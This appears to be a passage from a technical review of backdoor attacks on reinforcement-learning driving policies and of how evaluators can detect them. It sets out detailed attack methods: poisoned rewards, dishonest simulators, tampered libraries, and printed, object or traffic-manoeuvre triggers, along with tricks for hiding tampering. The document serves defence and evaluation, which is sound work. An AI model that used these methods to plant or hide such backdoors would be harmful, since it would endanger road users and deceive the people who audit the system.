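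That protection is incomplete. Their own method, Q-Incept, rewrites the training record so that a good action appears as the target action. For example, if the car waited and stayed safe, the altered record shows that it saw the pattern, turned left and stayed safe. In the small task, the target action then appears to be worth 1 + 99 = 100, against 99 for the alternative. Q-Incept reached 100% on Safety Car and 61.6% on Highway Merge (standard deviation 23.3 points). The dishonest simulator described earlier has much the same effect because it returns the car unharmed to the junction. In both cases, the value calculated for the target action still includes future rewards, but those rewards come from a different action.

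### What happens inside the network

The reward calculation explains why training favours the turn in every scene, but not how the finished network produces it. The simplest explanation is that the pattern raises the turn's score by more than the traffic lowers it. The last layer of a typical policy network scores each action by adding up weighted features, one of which might respond to the pattern and many others to the road. Suppose that an approaching truck contributes −6 to the score for turning left, relative to waiting, and that the pattern contributes +12. Without the pattern, the difference is −6, and softmax gives the left turn a probability of about 0.2%. With the pattern, the difference is +6 and the probability is about 99.8%.

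The pattern could also work by suppressing the features that respond to traffic, so that information about the truck never reaches the last layer. The car would drive the same way in either case, but the scores would differ. If the features add up, a truck should still lower the score for turning left, and an extreme enough scene might prevent the turn. If the pattern suppresses the traffic features, the score should hardly change.

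In a grid world with lava, Vyas and colleagues recorded 256 neurons of a backdoored policy network and compared 3,682 moments when the goal was in view with 3,219 when the trigger was. Some neurons responded very differently to the trigger, even though it was made of ordinary lava squares arranged in a cross, and the differences were statistically significant. A two-dimensional plot of hidden features from backdoored game-playing agents in *PolicyGuard* (2026) also shows triggered moments clearly separated from ordinary ones. Such plots can exaggerate the gaps between groups, so this is weaker evidence than a statistical test.

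The feature that responds to the trigger seems to contribute almost nothing when the trigger is absent. *UNIDOOR* (2025) plotted the neuron activity of clean and backdoored policies on ordinary inputs, and the two looked the same.

In image classifiers, the effect of a trigger can be summarised as a single direction. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) takes the average feature vector of images with the trigger, subtracts the average for the same images without it, and scales the result to length 1:

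d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖

A driving policy might have a similar direction that leads to the left turn. This is an extrapolation from classifiers, which label one image at a time and, unlike a driving policy, don't have to account for the consequences of their output.

The best evidence that the scene loses its influence comes from *SHINE*, a defence by Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024). It starts from episodes in which an agent failed and picks out the moments that contributed most to the failure. It then hides as much of the input as possible at those moments while keeping the agent's action the same. Whatever remains visible is probably the trigger. The paper reports that the method identified the triggers faithfully in tests on seven simulated environments. If the agent still takes the same action with most of the scene hidden, the scene was not needed to produce that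 action. But a different scene might still have prevented it. The method also assumes a single trigger with a fixed shape and position.

*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) shows that a network can contain a separate route from trigger to action. The route is a path of neurons that stays inactive on ordinary inputs. When the trigger appears, each layer strengthens the signal until the network selects the target action. The researchers built this path by editing the network directly, so it demonstrates what is possible, not what training normally produces.

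None of these studies compared how a trigger and an oncoming vehicle affect a driving policy's internal computation. The claim that the pattern outweighs the truck is therefore an inference from the policy's behaviour and the reward calculation. Modelling this as a sum of features is convenient, but nobody has confirmed that the policy works that way.

### From a harmless step to a crash

During training, the pattern usually appears for one step at a time. In the *SleeperNets* analysis, the chance that the next state also contains the trigger equals the poisoning rate, which was at most 0.5% in the driving tasks. SleeperNets adds the trigger to the record after the episode has ended, so the simulated car never reacts to it. When an attacker uses fixed rewards and tampers during the episode, the car may steer left, but the pattern is almost always gone on the next step and the policy can correct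 the car's course.

A pattern printed on a lamp post appears in every observation while it is in view, and a policy without memory makes a new decision from each one. If the policy makes ten decisions a second, the car is travelling at 36 km/h, and the target action turns it left by 20 degrees a second, one step turns the car by 2 degrees. If the policy steers back on the next step, the car ends up less than 4 cm to the left of its original path. If the pattern stays in view for two seconds, the policy chooses the left turn twenty times in a row. The car turns by 40 degrees and moves almost 7 metres sideways, which is enough to carry it into the oncoming lane.

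Kiourti and colleagues measured this build-up in their Atari experiments by keeping the trigger on the screen until the agent lost a life. *BehaviorGuard* (2026), a proposed defence, lists persistent repetition of the target action and a sharp drop in return among the usual signs of an active backdoor in a single agent.

An attack is also easier to train when the agent can correct a wrong action at the next step. One of the *SleeperNets* tasks was trading bitcoin, with a target action that bet everything on a fall in the price. Most attacks succeeded, which Rathbun and colleagues attribute to the agent's ability to reverse the trade the next day. If a wrong action loses little reward in one step, the attacker needs only a small bonus to make the agent prefer it. The trained policy can then repeat the action for as long as the trigger lasts, causing harm that training never measured.

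This also limits how well a published success rate predicts a crash. *SleeperNets* measures success by adding the trigger to scenes from normal driving. After turning in response to the pattern for a full second, a car is at an odd angle across the lane, which rarely happens in normal driving. The policy might keep turning from there or do something else. The pattern might also leave the camera's view as the car turns, and the policy would then return to its ordinary behaviour in a position it has seldom had to recover from. How well a real pattern keeps working as the vehicle moves also depends on distance, angle and lighting.

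### Landmarks that a policy learns by accident

A policy can learn to turn left at a landmark even when there is no attacker. If every car in a set of recorded drives turned left just after passing a certain petrol station, a policy trained to copy the drivers might learn to turn left at petrol stations regardless of the route it was supposed to follow.

Researchers call this kind of mistake causal confusion. The policy relies on something that accompanies the right action instead of what makes it right. The standard example, retold in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), is a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The driver brakes because of a hazard on the road, but a policy that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes two more cases.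 A policy that receives the car's speed may learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and one that receives past observations may learn to repeat its last action. So far, each case has needed either its own fix or a laborious general one, which is to keep asking an expert for the right action during training.

Newer driving models have related problems. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (Oh and Lee, 2026) studied models that combine video with language to choose whether to stop, slow down or keep speed. In videos of accidents, hiding the object that caused the accident changed the models' decisions about as often as hiding an irrelevant one, whereas people change their decisions only when the cause is hidden. Training the models to explain how the accident could have been avoided mainly made them more cautious, without changing how they looked at the scene. One model's success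 rate rose from 21.7% to 45.7% on scenes that called for stopping, but fell from 59.3% to 45.1% on scenes that called for keeping speed. A similar shift remained after further training with reinforcement learning. Oh and Lee also cite studies in which models earned competitive driving scores from the car's status and navigation signals, without using the camera. A good driving score is therefore weak evidence that a model is responding to the traffic.

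An accidental landmark differs from a planted trigger in what the training data contain. Suppose that 200 recorded cars passed the petrol station and that 30 of them waited for oncoming traffic before turning. The data then include many moments when the station is in view and the correct action is to brake. A policy that always turned at the station would get those moments wrong, so training pushes the policy to keep responding to traffic. The trained policy would probably still turn left when it should have gone straight on, but only after waiting for a gap. With a backdoor, the data train the policy to turn regardless of traffic, because the attacker has cancelled or falsified the consequences of turning into it.

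The accidental case becomes as dangerous as the planted one if no recorded car met traffic at the petrol station. The data then fit "turn left at the station" and "turn left at the station when the road is clear" equally well. Those records don't determine what the policy will do when a truck is coming, although it may have learned to wait from other junctions.

Reinforcement learning can correct such a mistake if the simulator sometimes puts traffic near the landmark. A policy that turns in front of a truck there crashes and loses reward, and no tampered reward offsets the loss. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) lists this approach among the remedies for causal confusion. Its example is RAD, which trains a driving policy by reinforcement learning in reconstructed scenes, with rewards designed to teach real causes and effects. The paper also lists ChauffeurNet's remedy,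 which randomly removes the car's past motion from the input during training so that the policy can't depend on it.

Accidental shortcuts also complicate the comparison with clean policies. Policies trained on the same recorded drives can all learn to turn at the petrol station, so a suspect policy that behaves like them may still be unsafe. An evaluator needs at least one comparison policy whose training data came from somewhere else.

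## What the pattern can be and how reliably it works on a moving vehicle

A trigger can work only if it changes the policy's sensor inputs. A poster on a lamp post has no effect on a policy whose only input about the road is a list of LiDAR distances, since a flat poster changes hardly any of them. The foam plus sign that sent Rathbun and colleagues' robot spinning left into a wall had a shape that its depth camera could detect. An evaluator can therefore start with the policy's list of inputs and rule out every trigger that would not affect them.

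The remaining triggers mostly fall into four kinds:

| Trigger | Who could produce it on a road | How often it would occur by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Digital patch: a change to the sensor data inside the car | Someone with access to the data between the sensor and the network | Almost never |
| Printed patch | Anyone with a printer who can reach the roadside | Almost never, if the design is unusual |
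| Ordinary object or condition, such as a traffic cone, a cyclist in yellow or mud on the road | Almost anyone, and sometimes it needs nobody | From rarely to many times a day |
| Movement of other cars | One or more drivers, without special equipment | Rarely for a coordinated manoeuvre, constantly for a simple one |

Ashcraft and colleagues describe a trade-off for attackers. An in-distribution trigger, such as a common object, is easy to produce on the road, but it can also turn up in the buyer's own tests, where it may expose the backdoor or worsen the policy's results so much that the buyer rejects it. An out-of-distribution trigger, which the policy would never meet in ordinary operation, stays hidden during those tests but is hard to produce in front of a real sensor.

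This trade-off helps an evaluator set priorities. Ordinary test driving already covers common sights. If a policy has passed ten thousand traffic cones without swerving, a plain traffic cone is very unlikely to be its trigger. Deliberate tests are most useful for things that someone could easily stage but that rarely or never appeared in the test drives.

### Digital patches

A digital patch, such as the grey square in the *TrojDRL* experiments on Atari games, changes the data after the sensor has recorded them. For the grid-world agents that walked into lava, Ashcraft and colleagues used a trigger that multiplied every number in the observation by a constant or added a constant to it, which no physical object could do.

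On a road, only someone who can alter the data between the camera and the network could insert a digital patch. Ashcraft and colleagues consider such access unrealistic for most systems. A dishonest supplier of camera software might have it, but could also cause a crash without a backdoor, for example by erasing an oncoming car from the image. Digital patches are therefore a fairly low-priority threat. They are still useful for testing, because software can easily paste a candidate pattern into thousands of recorded frames.

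A pattern that works when pasted into an image may not work on the road. The pasted copy always has the same size, angle and brightness, but a real pattern grows, tilts and passes through shadow in the camera image as the car moves. Chen and colleagues cite this sensitivity to viewpoint, distance and lighting as a reason to use the movements of other cars as a trigger instead.

### Printed patches on a small robot

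The most detailed measurements of a printed trigger come from Huang and colleagues' tests on a TurtleBot3 robot. A left turn was one of four target actions. The robot had to reach a goal in a room with fixed obstacles, and its policy learned the task in simulation. The researchers then laid the printed patch on the floor along the real robot's route and varied the robot's starting direction.

They compared their own method with three earlier ones, all at a 5% poisoning rate. They repeated the comparison with two learning algorithms, PPO and its predecessor TRPO.

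| Method | Attack success, PPO | Goal reached without the patch, PPO | Attack success, TRPO | Goal reached without the patch, TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean policy) | – | 91.1% | – | 93.4% |
| *SleeperNets* | 21.3% | 88.7% | 11.9% | 87.9% |
| *TrojDRL* | 34.5% | 85.6% | 43.9% | 82.5% |
| *BadRL* | 57.0% | 87.3% | 46.5% | 88.2% |
| Huang and colleagues' method | 83.5% | 89.1% | 76.3% | 90.7% |

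*SleeperNets* did worst, despite its perfect scores in simulated driving, where the researchers inserted the trigger directly into the observation.

Huang and colleagues attribute the earlier methods' poor results largely to the LiDAR. The patch changes only the camera image, while the LiDAR readings depend on where the robot is. Suppose the policy learned to turn left at the patch when a wall was close on the robot's right. If the robot later encounters the patch in the middle of the room, the camera image may resemble those from training, but the combination of image and distances is new, so the policy may respond weakly or not at all.

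A comparison by Huang and colleagues supports this account. Their method exposed the policy to many versions of the patch during training, and the success rate fell from 83.5% to 43.4% when they used a single fixed patch instead. However, the experiments do not separate the effect of the LiDAR from the effect of the camera's changing view. Success also fell, to 56.7%, when they left out simulated changes in the patch's size, angle and lighting during training. A more direct test would keep the camera image constant and change only the LiDAR readings, but they do not report one.

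Context can weaken a real trigger, so it may not force a turn in all traffic or surroundings. It may work beside a wall and fail in an open space, so one uneventful approach to a candidate pattern is weak evidence that the pattern is harmless. If a trigger works on 21.3% of approaches, and each approach is independent of the others, a tester needs 13 approaches for a 95% chance of seeing the turn at least once. At 83.5%, two approaches are enough. Testers should vary the surroundings between approaches, because a trigger that fails in one setting may fail there every time.

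### From a small robot to a car

The robot's results do not transfer directly to a car. Its top speed was 0.22 metres a second, which is less than 1 km/h. The trained left turn combined 60% of that speed with 90% of the maximum turning rate, so the robot would follow a circle with a radius of about 7 cm, which is closer to spinning on the spot than to steering across a lane. Huang and colleagues report a success rate of 83.5% across all four target actions, but no separate rate for left turns.

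Distance is a bigger problem for a printed trigger on a road. In training, the patch covered 16 of the 84 pixels across the robot's image. To fill the same share of the image's width on a car camera with a 60-degree field of view, a pattern would have to be almost 9 metres wide at a distance of 40 metres, or 1.1 metres wide at 5 metres. A backdoor that needs the pattern to look about that large would therefore respond to a poster only at close range, and a car travelling at 50 km/h covers the last 5 metres in less than 0.4 seconds.

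A car waiting to turn left at a junction is at greater risk than one travelling at speed. A pattern on a nearby lamp post may stay at the same size and angle in its camera view for many seconds while traffic approaches from the other direction. Tests of printed patterns should therefore include stationary and slow-moving cars, even though these tests look less demanding than tests at speed.

*Detector Collapse* (2024) examined distance and angle more systematically, using a backdoored object detector, a network that finds and labels the objects in an image. The researchers recorded 100 consecutive frames in each of several positions, at distances of 1 to 5 metres and angles of 15 to 165 degrees. With a fixed pattern as the trigger, the success rate fell significantly as the distance and angle changed. They also activated a backdoor with a real basketball, so an evaluator who tests only printed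 patterns could miss a more dependable trigger.

### Ordinary objects and conditions

A trigger can be an ordinary object, such as a balloon or traffic cone, that anyone can bring to a street without arousing suspicion. The main experiments with such objects used image-based driving models that were not trained with reinforcement learning. They show which objects a network can learn to associate with bad behaviour, but their success rates may not apply to a reinforcement-learning policy.

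Two of these studies used models that combine vision and language. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024) used a red balloon as the trigger. The researchers collected 100 real images, each showing at least one person holding a balloon. They expect the model to react less often when the balloon is further away or when more pedestrians and cyclists are in view. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) used graffiti and text that mixed languages as triggers. The backdoored model did better than the original on most measures of normal performance, so a buyer would not have suspected a backdoor from those scores.

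Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) used traffic cones and patches of mud as triggers in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*. When the trigger was present, the backdoored network was meant to report every lane 60 pixels to one side of its true position. One network did this with a success rate of 74.2% on street images to which software had added mud. The rate was 57% on 100 photographs the researchers took of real cones on closed roads, by day and by night. It fell to between 45% and 49% when they used software to add rain, blur or obstructions to those photographs.

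These percentages measure how many lane points ended up close to where the attacker wanted them. No car was steering by the output, so they don't measure how many cars would have left their lane. The drop from 74.2% to 57% reflects a change of object as well as the move to real photographs. Even so, the cones worked often enough in poor conditions that an evaluator should not rely on bad weather to disable a trigger.

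An object can also act as a trigger only in a particular form, such as the oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet in *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026). The driving system in that paper predicts the next few frames of video, then plans a path from them. The backdoored version predicted a road without the rider and kept going when it should have slowed down or stopped. The table shows how often both failures occurred together.

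| What the camera saw | Backdoored system | Clean system |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow delivery rider in all four input frames | 86.2% | 12.5% |
| Yellow delivery rider, including scenes where only some frames showed the rider | 64.8% | 5.7% |
| Rider in blue | 24.6% | Not reported |
| Yellow bicycle | 31.4% | Not reported |

The backdoor worked best when the rider stayed in view, so showing a candidate object only briefly is not a fair test. The results for the blue rider and the yellow bicycle suggest that objects resembling the trigger can sometimes activate the backdoor. This helps an evaluator who does not know the exact trigger. If a policy makes unusually many mistakes around cyclists in bright clothing, the evaluator can vary the clothing, helmet and bicycle to see which combination makes the mistakes more frequent. However, Shuai and colleagues used recorded video, so the system's plan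 never affected what it saw next.

How often such a trigger appears by chance depends heavily on where the car drives. In a city where a large delivery company dresses its riders in yellow, a car might meet one every few minutes, and local test drives would probably expose a backdoor tied to them. Test drives in another country might never include such a rider. An evaluator should therefore compare where the policy was tested with where it will operate, and add to the tests any objects that are common in the operating area but were missing.

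### Two cars passing at once

The most relevant experiment on forcing a left turn in simulated traffic is the MetaDrive study that Chen and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. The trigger for the sudden left turn was two cars overtaking the agent's car at the same time, one on each side. Any two drivers who can coordinate their speeds could produce this trigger without colliding with anyone or driving in an obviously aggressive way.

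The agent in this experiment received a list of 259 numbers rather than camera images. The numbers described its own motion, its route and the distances to surrounding vehicles, much as a LiDAR sensor would measure them. The results therefore show that the positions of other cars can act as a trigger, but they provide no evidence about printed patterns.

The agent learned from recorded driving, and the researchers tampered with 10% of the training data. They averaged each result over 100 drives. On the easy maps, the clean agent had a return of 388 and completed every drive. Without the trigger, the backdoored agent did nearly as well, with a return of 368 and no failures. When the two cars overtook it, its return fell to 8 and it failed on every drive.

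Chen and colleagues also tested two more complicated triggers on the same maps:

| Trigger | Return without the trigger | Return with the trigger | Drives failed with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars pass at the same time, one on each side | 368 | 8 | 100% |
| One car passes on one side while another overtakes | 360 | 15 | 100% |
| One car brakes suddenly ahead on the left while another overtakes | 385 | 131 | 90% |

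The results for the medium and hard tasks are less dependable because the paper's tables label them inconsistently. One table gives a clean return of 319 for the medium task and 267 for the hard task, and another reverses the two figures. The results for the easy task differ only slightly between tables.

Even on the easy task, the failure rate does not count left turns directly, because it counts every drive in which the car did not reach its destination. The main results also show the clean agent only in ordinary traffic. Applying *TrojDRL*'s check on clean policies here would mean also testing the clean agent while the same two cars overtake it. Two cars passing at a safe distance should not trouble a competent driver, and the large drop in return makes a backdoor by far the most likely explanation, but an evaluator who repeats the experiment should include that test.

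The failure rate also depended on the learning algorithm. The figures above come from COptiDICE, an algorithm for learning from recorded data. With BCQ, another such algorithm, the backdoored agent failed on 69% of the easy drives when the trigger was present. An agent that copied the recorded actions failed on 90%, but it also failed on 33% without the trigger. Two defences applied during training did not prevent the failures when the target action was a left turn.

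### Near misses and chance encounters

Chen and colleagues found that the agent at first also turned when the traffic merely resembled the trigger, for example when only one car passed. On the easy maps, such traffic caused it to fail on 100% of drives. The agent's observations are very similar in both cases, and nothing in the training data had taught it to tell them apart.

The researchers then added counterexamples, recordings of similar traffic in which the agent drove correctly. Failures after traffic that only resembled the trigger fell to 0% on the easy maps, while the exact trigger still caused a failure every time. Ashcraft and colleagues saw the same problem in a memory game where the trigger was a pattern of coloured walls. Their agents often misbehaved when they saw similar patterns, and counterexamples made this less common.

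Counterexamples make a backdoor much harder to find, because a rough imitation of the trigger no longer sets it off. With counterexamples, a policy's good behaviour when one car passes is also no evidence of how it will behave when two pass together. Tests with surrounding traffic should therefore include combinations of cars as well as single ones.

However, the evaluator may not need to match every detail. Chen and colleagues tried to train a backdoor that responded only when the two cars passed at a speed of 60. They added counterexamples at other speeds, but the trigger still worked from 25 to 80 mph. Testing at a few well-spaced speeds might therefore be enough to reveal this kind of backdoor.

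Bad weather did not reliably stop the trigger from working. In simulated fog that removed 5% of the LiDAR readings, the backdoored agent failed on 89% of drives with the trigger present on one of the harder maps, compared with 100% in normal conditions. In simulated rain, it again failed on 100%. The rain reduced tyre grip but did not affect the sensors, so the test covered only part of what real rain does.

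To estimate how often the triggers occur by chance, Chen and colleagues searched NGSIM, a set of vehicle movements that US researchers recorded on two motorways and two city roads in 2005 and 2006. One trigger, two cars passing another car simultaneously, occurred in 0.130% of passing events. The estimates for the other two triggers, 0.100% and 0.065%, are rougher because they use the same count of passing events as the denominator.

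These percentages are shares of passing events, not of driving time. Suppose a car on a busy motorway experiences 20 passing events an hour, a figure invented for this example. At 0.130%, it would encounter the two-car trigger about once every 38 hours. A short acceptance test would probably miss the trigger, but a fleet of 1,000 such cars would encounter it about 26 times an hour, so even a trigger this rare can endanger the public without any attacker on the road.

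A backdoor triggered by a simpler movement would be easier to detect. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained an agent to brake suddenly when a single car passed it. The backdoored agent failed on every easy drive when this happened. The researchers point out that such a backdoor would quickly become obvious because cars pass one another all the time.

### Arrangements and sequences

Other cars can trigger the backdoor through their positions at one moment, which *BehaviorGuard* calls an instant trigger, or through the order of their movements, which it calls a sequential trigger. The distinction affects testing because a policy without memory can respond to the cars' positions, and to their speeds if the observation includes them, but not to a sequence that only past observations would reveal.

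Ashcraft and colleagues tested an instant trigger on a simulated three-wheeled robot car with LiDAR. The car had to reach a green circle and avoid a red one while several blocks moved around. The trigger was two blocks that stayed at fixed positions relative to the car, for example one on each side. Backdoored policies drove to the red circle in 98% of episodes with the trigger and reached the green circle in 98% of episodes without it. Clean policies went to the red circle in only 3% to 4% of episodes with the trigger and reached the green circle in 99% of episodes without it.

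These policies had no memory, so they responded to the blocks' positions at each moment. The blocks could drift into the right positions by chance, but a tester who placed them at random would be unlikely to find the exact arrangement. Ashcraft and colleagues describe their four environments as toy problems, and none involves realistic traffic.

The same study found that in-distribution triggers can be hard to train. In the grid world where the trigger was a pattern of ordinary lava squares, only 99 of 741 backdoored policies learned to respond to it at least 95% of the time, compared with 239 of 240 in the robot-car task. The low success rate offers a buyer little protection, because an attacker can train many policies and deliver one that works.

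Yu and Liu (2022), in *Don't Watch Me*, tested a sequential trigger on simulated motorways, two-way roads and roundabouts. The attacker drove one nearby car through a short series of speed changes, with or without lane changes. The backdoored policy then took actions intended to cause a crash, not specifically a left turn. The policy received the positions, speeds and headings of nearby vehicles instead of images.

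Yu and Liu compared a network with a memory of earlier observations, a network with an attention mechanism (which gives more weight to the vehicles that matter most), and a network with both. They counted an attack as successful if the car crashed within a set time after the manoeuvre.

| Network | Attack success across four tests |
|---|---|
| Attention but no memory | 0% to 31% |
| Memory but no attention | 33% to 79% |
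| Memory and attention | 98.5% to 100% |

The network with both features also drove best in ordinary traffic, and adding a backdoor changed its return there by at most 3.1%. With the backdoor, it crashed within about 2 to 4 seconds of the manoeuvre on average. Even the clean version of this network crashed in 20% of ordinary roundabout episodes, so some of the roundabout crashes that followed the trigger may have had nothing to do with the backdoor.

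An evaluator should therefore find out whether the policy has a memory or receives several past observations at once. If neither is true, still scenes can cover much of what the policy could respond to, as long as they vary the arrangement of objects and vehicles and the speeds in its observations. If either is true, the tests also need moving traffic in which nearby cars change lanes, brake and accelerate in different orders. No test programme can cover every such sequence, and in Yu and Liu's experiments a single car needed only four or five time steps to complete the trigger.

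## Checking the data, rewards, simulator and weights

An evaluator can look for a backdoor before running the policy by examining how the developer made the policy. This check comes first because the evaluator doesn't need any idea of what the trigger looks like. For example, a false reward conflicts with the rest of the training record whether the trigger is a printed patch or two passing cars. But the check requires the training records, which a supplier who planted a backdoor has good reason to withhold or edit.

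### Where tampering can enter

*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* defines the point of infection as the earliest compromised stage of development. If a developer installs a tampered software library, for example, the infection happens at installation, even though the backdoor doesn't form until training. An evaluator therefore has to ask about both the training run and everything the developer brought in from outside.

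| Point of entry | Records to request | Signs of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Outsourced training | The exact observations, actions and rewards the algorithm learned from, and a separate log from the simulator | The two logs disagree, or the supplier will not provide them |
| Purchased or externally annotated data | The original sensor recordings, the dataset's hash and a list of who edited it | Rewards that don't match the driving, or left turns for no visible reason |
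| Third-party simulator | Source code and a log of the actions the policy chose | The simulated car does something other than what the policy chose |
| Training libraries | Exact versions, hashes and source code | Differences from the official release, or code that changes rewards or observations |
| Downloaded weights | The original publisher's name and a hash from the end of training | A different hash, or an account name that imitates a known publisher's |

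A hash is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the code. *BAFFLE* recommends that dataset owners publish hashes so that users can check their downloads. A matching hash shows that nobody changed the file after publication, but it doesn't show that the publisher was honest.

Outside workers often label driving data. Chen and colleagues point out that the company Scale AI is credited with labelling the nuScenes and PandaSet datasets, and that workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled BDD100K. Nothing suggests that any of them tampered with the data, but people in their position could. An attacker could also realistically plant a backdoor through a software library. In the torchtriton incident, a malicious package in a public store of Python software took precedence over the genuine one during installation.

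### Recalculating the rewards

The most direct test is to recalculate every reward from the logged driving and compare it with the recorded one. In MetaDrive, the simulator Chen and colleagues used, the reward for a step is the distance the car advanced along the road, minus 5 if it hit another vehicle and minus 10 if it left the road. If the car moved from 41.2 to 42.0 metres along the road without incident, the reward should be 0.8, so a logged reward of 5.0 is wrong. Chen and colleagues set their tampered rewards to half the maximum final reward, which would rarely match the distance covered in a single step.

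Rathbun and colleagues consider reward tampering relatively easy to detect with such checks, because a reward is a single number and usually follows a fixed rule. The evaluator needs a trustworthy copy of the reward function and of the quantities it uses, such as positions and collisions.

Checking a sample of the records is not enough. At the 0.025% poisoning rate of the *TrojDRL* experiments, a set of 100,000 records would contain 25 altered ones, and a random sample of 1,000 would have only a 22% chance of including at least one. To raise that chance to 95%, the evaluator would need to check about 11,300 records, and a computer can check all 100,000 just as easily.

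Some attacks, including *SleeperNets*, change the records in the training program's memory after the simulator has produced them, so the simulator's own log would contain the original rewards and look clean. The developer should therefore save a second log of exactly what the algorithm learned from, and the evaluator should compare the two line by line.

Searching for unusually large rewards is quicker, but it finds only careless tampering. The very large rewards in the *SleeperNets* runs on Highway Merge would stand out. Kiourti and colleagues used altered rewards of +1 and −1, which are within the normal range. *BAFFLE* used a reward higher than 75% of those in the clean dataset, partly because many very high rewards would look suspicious.

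That choice leaves another clue, because every tampered record in a *BAFFLE* dataset has the same reward. The driving dataset had 100,000 records, so tampering with 10% of them produced 10,000 identical rewards. If untampered rewards vary continuously, these would form a spike in a histogram. An attacker could hide the spike by varying the rewards slightly, but recalculating the rewards would still expose the tampered records.

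### Finding left turns without a reason

Reward checks are little help with a policy that copies recorded actions, because an attacker can plant a backdoor in it by altering only the actions. The evaluator should also compare each recorded action with what the car did next. If someone changes "straight on" to "hard left" in a recording and leaves the later observations unchanged, the car will appear to steer hard left without turning. Neither *BAFFLE* nor Chen and colleagues report trying this check. It would miss the attack if the attacker really drove the car through the turn or edited the later observations to match.

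The next step is to list the left turns that the recorded scene does not justify. MetaDrive's observations include the direction to the next point on the route, so a program can pick out every hard left turn made while the route goes straight and the lane ahead is clear. Some of these turns will have innocent explanations, such as a driver correcting a drift to the right. The evaluator should look for what the others have in common, such as two cars passing at once just before the turn or an identical patch of pixels in the images. A feature that most of them share is a candidate trigger to test on the policy itself.

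An event that is far more common in the data than on the road is also suspicious. In real traffic, two cars rarely pass a third at the same time, but Chen and colleagues put this manoeuvre into the tenth of the training data they tampered with. They also added an equal number of counterexamples with similar traffic. Anyone who compared the passing manoeuvres in that dataset with ordinary traffic would probably notice the excess.

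### Checking what the simulator does with each action

Recalculating the rewards would not expose Daze, the dishonest simulator that gives the policy random control if it ignores the trigger, because the rewards are genuine. The evaluator has to compare the action the policy chose with the action the simulator carried out. Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators, whose code the developer can read, though they warn that code review is not infallible. A reviewer should look for code that:

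- replaces the policy's action with another one;
- returns a new observation without moving the simulated world forward;
- treats one particular action differently from the rest;
- occasionally adds an object or a mark to what the policy sees.

Legitimate simulators also do some of these things. Developers often add random noise to images and actions during training, a technique called domain randomization, so that the policy can cope with the real world. Rathbun and colleagues warn that an attacker could hide Daze among such features. Their physical depth camera sometimes recorded large areas of false zeros near bright objects, so even a strange-looking image can pass for a simulated sensor fault.

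Ordinary random noise should not depend on which action the policy has just chosen, but Daze overrides the policy only after it fails to choose the target action. The evaluator can therefore group the logged steps by chosen action and count how often the simulator overrode the policy immediately afterwards. If overrides follow every action except a left turn in scenes with a certain object, the evaluator should suspect that the object is a trigger and the left turn is its target action. Rathbun and colleagues call for methods that find such correlations, but expect that keeping false alarms low will be difficult.

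If the supplier keeps the code secret, the evaluator can estimate the executed action from the car's motion. The evaluator uses a separate vehicle model to predict where each chosen action should have taken the car, then looks for steps where the simulated car went somewhere else. This should not require a huge search. In the Intersection task, the trigger appeared in 1.0% of training steps and the simulator executed random actions in 2.3%, or about 20,000 and 46,000 steps out of 2 million. In the Atari games, only 0.12% to 0.23% of steps had random actions. Random actions also become less frequent as the policy learns the target action, so the evaluator should include plenty of data from early in training.

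### Retraining in an independent simulator

The evaluator can also train a new policy for the same task in a simulator from another source. A backdoor that came from the original simulator should be absent from the new policy. The evaluator can then run both on the same logged scenes and list the moments when the supplied policy turns left and the new one waits.

Retraining with only the simulator changed may not be enough. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* describes a tampered version of the component that stores experience during training. It changes rewards when it detects the trigger, so every policy trained with it can acquire the backdoor, even if the developer retrains with a different network. In six Atari games, these policies took the target action between 23% and 100% of the time when the trigger was present. The paper argues that this attack defeats any defence that retrains with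 the same code, but reports no test of such a defence. An independent retraining should therefore use different libraries and, where possible, different data.

Comparing a policy's return with that of one retrained policy is a poor test, because returns also vary between clean training runs, as they did for the clean Hopper policies. Comparing the policies on individual scenes is more sensitive, but it can reveal the triggered turn only if the scenes contain the trigger or something close to it.

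### Clustering the network's activations

With the training data in hand, an evaluator can search for records that the network processes in an unusual way. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) developed this approach for classifiers. A backdoored classifier may give two images the same label for different reasons, since it recognises ordinary features in one and the trigger in the other. Activation clustering tries to separate the two cases:

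1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Run the records through it and save the activations, or outputs, of the last hidden layer.
3. Compress each record's activations to a few numbers.
4. Divide the records into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that places each record with the nearest group centre and adjusts the centres to fit.

If a driving policy chooses from a fixed list of actions, the evaluator can apply the method to each action separately, so that ordinary and triggered left turns are in the same set. *BAFFLE* treated a group as suspicious if it contained less than 35% of the records. But *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that k-means produces two groups from any dataset, poisoned or not, and that the method separates records poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel.

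Kiourti and colleagues tried activation clustering on their backdoored agents, but k-means did not separate the altered states into their own group. They attribute the failure to the low poisoning rate, and a rough calculation supports this explanation. Suppose 25 of 100,000 records are altered. Let D be the distance between the average altered record and the average ordinary one, and let σ be the standard deviation of the ordinary records in the direction where they vary most. Assume this variation follows a bell curve and the altered records differ in some other direction, in which ordinary records hardly vary.

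The best split for k-means is the one that most reduces the total squared distance between the records and their group centres. The two main options reduce it by:

Separating the altered records: (25 × 99,975 / 100,000) × D² ≈ 25D²

Cutting all the records in half: 100,000 × (2/π) × σ² ≈ 63,700σ²

Separating the altered records is better only if D is more than about 50σ. With 10,000 altered records, the first figure rises to 9,000D², and 2.7σ is enough. Working on one action at a time also reduces the required distance, from 50σ to about 11σ if 5,000 of the records are left turns and all 25 altered records are among them.

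### Spectral signatures

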